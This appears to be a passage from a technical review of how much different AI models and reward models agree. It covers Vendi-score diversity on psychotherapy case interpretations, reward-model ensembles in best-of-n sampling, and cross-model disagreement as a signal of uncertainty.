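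Agreement on a multiple-choice test may be high partly because each question has a correct answer. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) used a task without one. Sixteen models from ten families read short descriptions of fictional psychotherapy patients and explained how a clinician might understand each case. Several explanations of the same case can be reasonable, so whether the models agree does not indicate whether they are right.

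Each model wrote 30 texts about each of 15 cases. An embedding model turned every text into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors served as the similarity of the texts. The researchers then calculated the Vendi score, which expresses the diversity of a set as an effective number of distinct items. To compute it for $n$ texts, they put the similarities in an $n \times n$ matrix, divided the matrix by $n$ and found its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1. The score is

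$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

For two texts with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The score is 1 for identical texts ($s=1$) and 2 for texts with $s=0$. With $s=0.9$, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and the score is about 1.22.

The sixteen models had an average score of 1.69, compared with 1.43 for sixteen texts by a single model about the same case. Vega-Barbas and colleagues added the single-model measurement after the main analysis. It slightly overstates that model's diversity because the prompt listed ten therapeutic approaches to choose from, and their order varied among the single model's texts but not among the sixteen models' texts. The true gap is therefore probably larger than 0.26.

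Even opposite interpretations could have similar vectors, because all the texts were in Spanish, described the same patient and followed the same outline. A score of 1.69 therefore doesn't mean that the models had fewer than two opinions. If every pair of texts had a similarity of at least 0.8, for instance, sixteen texts could score at most about 2.7.

Comparing the two scores is more informative. If all pairs of texts in a set were equally similar, a score of 1.69 would correspond to a similarity of 0.91, and a score of 1.43 to a similarity of 0.94. By this rough calculation, texts by different models were about one and a half times as far apart as texts by the same model. Using different models added diversity, but one model could have supplied much of what the panel produced.

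The models' choice of therapeutic approach is evidence of convergence that doesn't depend on the embedding model. On average, about 69% of the models (11 of 16) chose the same approach out of ten. The share was almost the same for cases written to allow several readings as for cases written to invite one shared approach that leads to a poor reading. However, nobody had independently checked that the first group was more open to interpretation.

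Which model disagreed most also depended on the rest of the panel. GPT-4o was the most divergent member in 67% of runs with an earlier panel of three models, but in 20% of runs with a panel of sixteen. Vega-Barbas and colleagues therefore advise against treating divergence as a fixed property of a model.

### Reward models from three families

Afrin and Shihab audited reward models in best-of-$n$ sampling. Their ensembles combined up to four reward models based on DeBERTa, Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B. Two small language models wrote between 2 and 32 answers to each of 200 test prompts. A separate reward model based on Llama-3-8B served as a proxy for true quality. The table gives results for 32 answers per prompt, in standardised score units.

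| Model writing the answers | Reward models in the ensemble | Effective size | Overstatement of the chosen answer | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | One DeBERTa | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| | Two DeBERTa | 1.10–1.16 | 1.00–1.03 | 1.64–1.72 |
| | Two DeBERTa, Gemma, Mistral | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | One DeBERTa | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| | Two DeBERTa | 1.09–1.13 | 0.87–1.06 | 1.44–1.63 |
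| | Two DeBERTa, Gemma, Mistral | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Going from one reward model to an ensemble of four reduced the overstatement of the chosen answer's quality by 33% and 46%, but it reduced the quality lost through poor choices by only 10% and 16%.

An effective size of about 1.5 for four members implies an error correlation of 0.52 to 0.56. This figure is approximate because the Llama-based reward model is a noisy measure of quality and may share errors with the members. The audit also can't show whether mixing model families helps more than adding another model from the same family, because both two-member ensembles contained only DeBERTa models.

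In a separate test, Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models held out of the ensemble, one based on Llama and one on Mistral. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Reward models with different origins can therefore disagree strongly where nobody can check the answer, but this disagreement doesn't show which is right.

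Afrin and Shihab don't report how the members' disagreement correlates with the error on the chosen answer, so the audits don't establish how well one predicts the other. The closest result comes from an audit of two reward models, where a fitted error correlation of 0.65 predicted an average disagreement of 0.147 and the measured value was 0.176. This tests the formula for average disagreement, but a formula can get the average right even if disagreement is no higher on answers the ensemble badly overrates than on other answers.

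### Confident answers that other models contradict

Disagreement between developers' models can still reveal errors that one model's uncertainty misses. In Kohli's test on MNLI, a panel of nine judges was right on 90.9% of the items on which all nine agreed, but on only 63.1% of the others. Unanimity helped separate easier items from harder ones, although the panel was wrong on 9.1% of the unanimous items.

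A common way to estimate a language model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and see how much its answers vary. This fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) therefore also compares the model's written answers with those of other models, using five models of 7 to 9 billion weights from different developers.

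Their measure of epistemic uncertainty is the average similarity among a model's own answers minus their average similarity to the other models' answers. For example, if a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another and 0.40 to the other models' answers, its epistemic uncertainty is 0.55. The model looks certain when tested alone because its answers are consistent, but they differ from the other models' answers.

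Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, the wrong answers had significantly higher epistemic uncertainty than the right ones. Across ten tasks, combining epistemic uncertainty with the variation in a model's own answers separated right from wrong answers better than that variation alone, with the same total number of sampled answers.

The method worked best on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions and translation. On the psychotherapy cases, a model could differ from all the others and still give a reasonable interpretation. Hamidieh and colleagues used another language model, Llama-3-70B, to decide which answers were correct, and it may make some of the same errors as the five models.

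### Which difference matters

Developers train their models on overlapping collections of public text, so a false claim or a common way of writing could reach all of them. This overlap is a plausible cause of the shared errors, but none of these studies demonstrates it. The models also have similar architectures and training objectives, and they answer the same questions, which invite the same mistakes. A developer may also train on text written by a competitor's model.

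In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend with accuracy. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, which suggests that later training plays a part. Using a different architecture, Mamba, did not appear to be enough to make a model's errors more distinct. But models with different architectures also differ in their data and training, and Goel and colleagues say that researchers would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable to establish the effects of similarity. Vega-Barbas and colleagues likewise could not tell whether the models had converged or the cases allowed fewer readings than intended.

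These studies also don't show how much diversity a new developer adds compared with a new seed, because none of them tested reseeded models on the same task. The error correlation of 0.39 among Kohli's judges is much lower than the rough estimate of 0.86 for the largest Delphi models, which differ only in seed. But the first number was computed from wrong labels and the second from losses in predicting text, so the measures alone could explain the difference.

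The public DataDecide models allow a controlled comparison because they include the same design trained with several seeds and on different collections of text. A researcher could measure the error correlation between two models that differ only in seed, then between two that also differ in training text. A much lower second correlation would be direct evidence that shared text contributes to shared errors. But the collections overlap, since both draw on public web pages, so a small difference would not rule out shared text as a cause.
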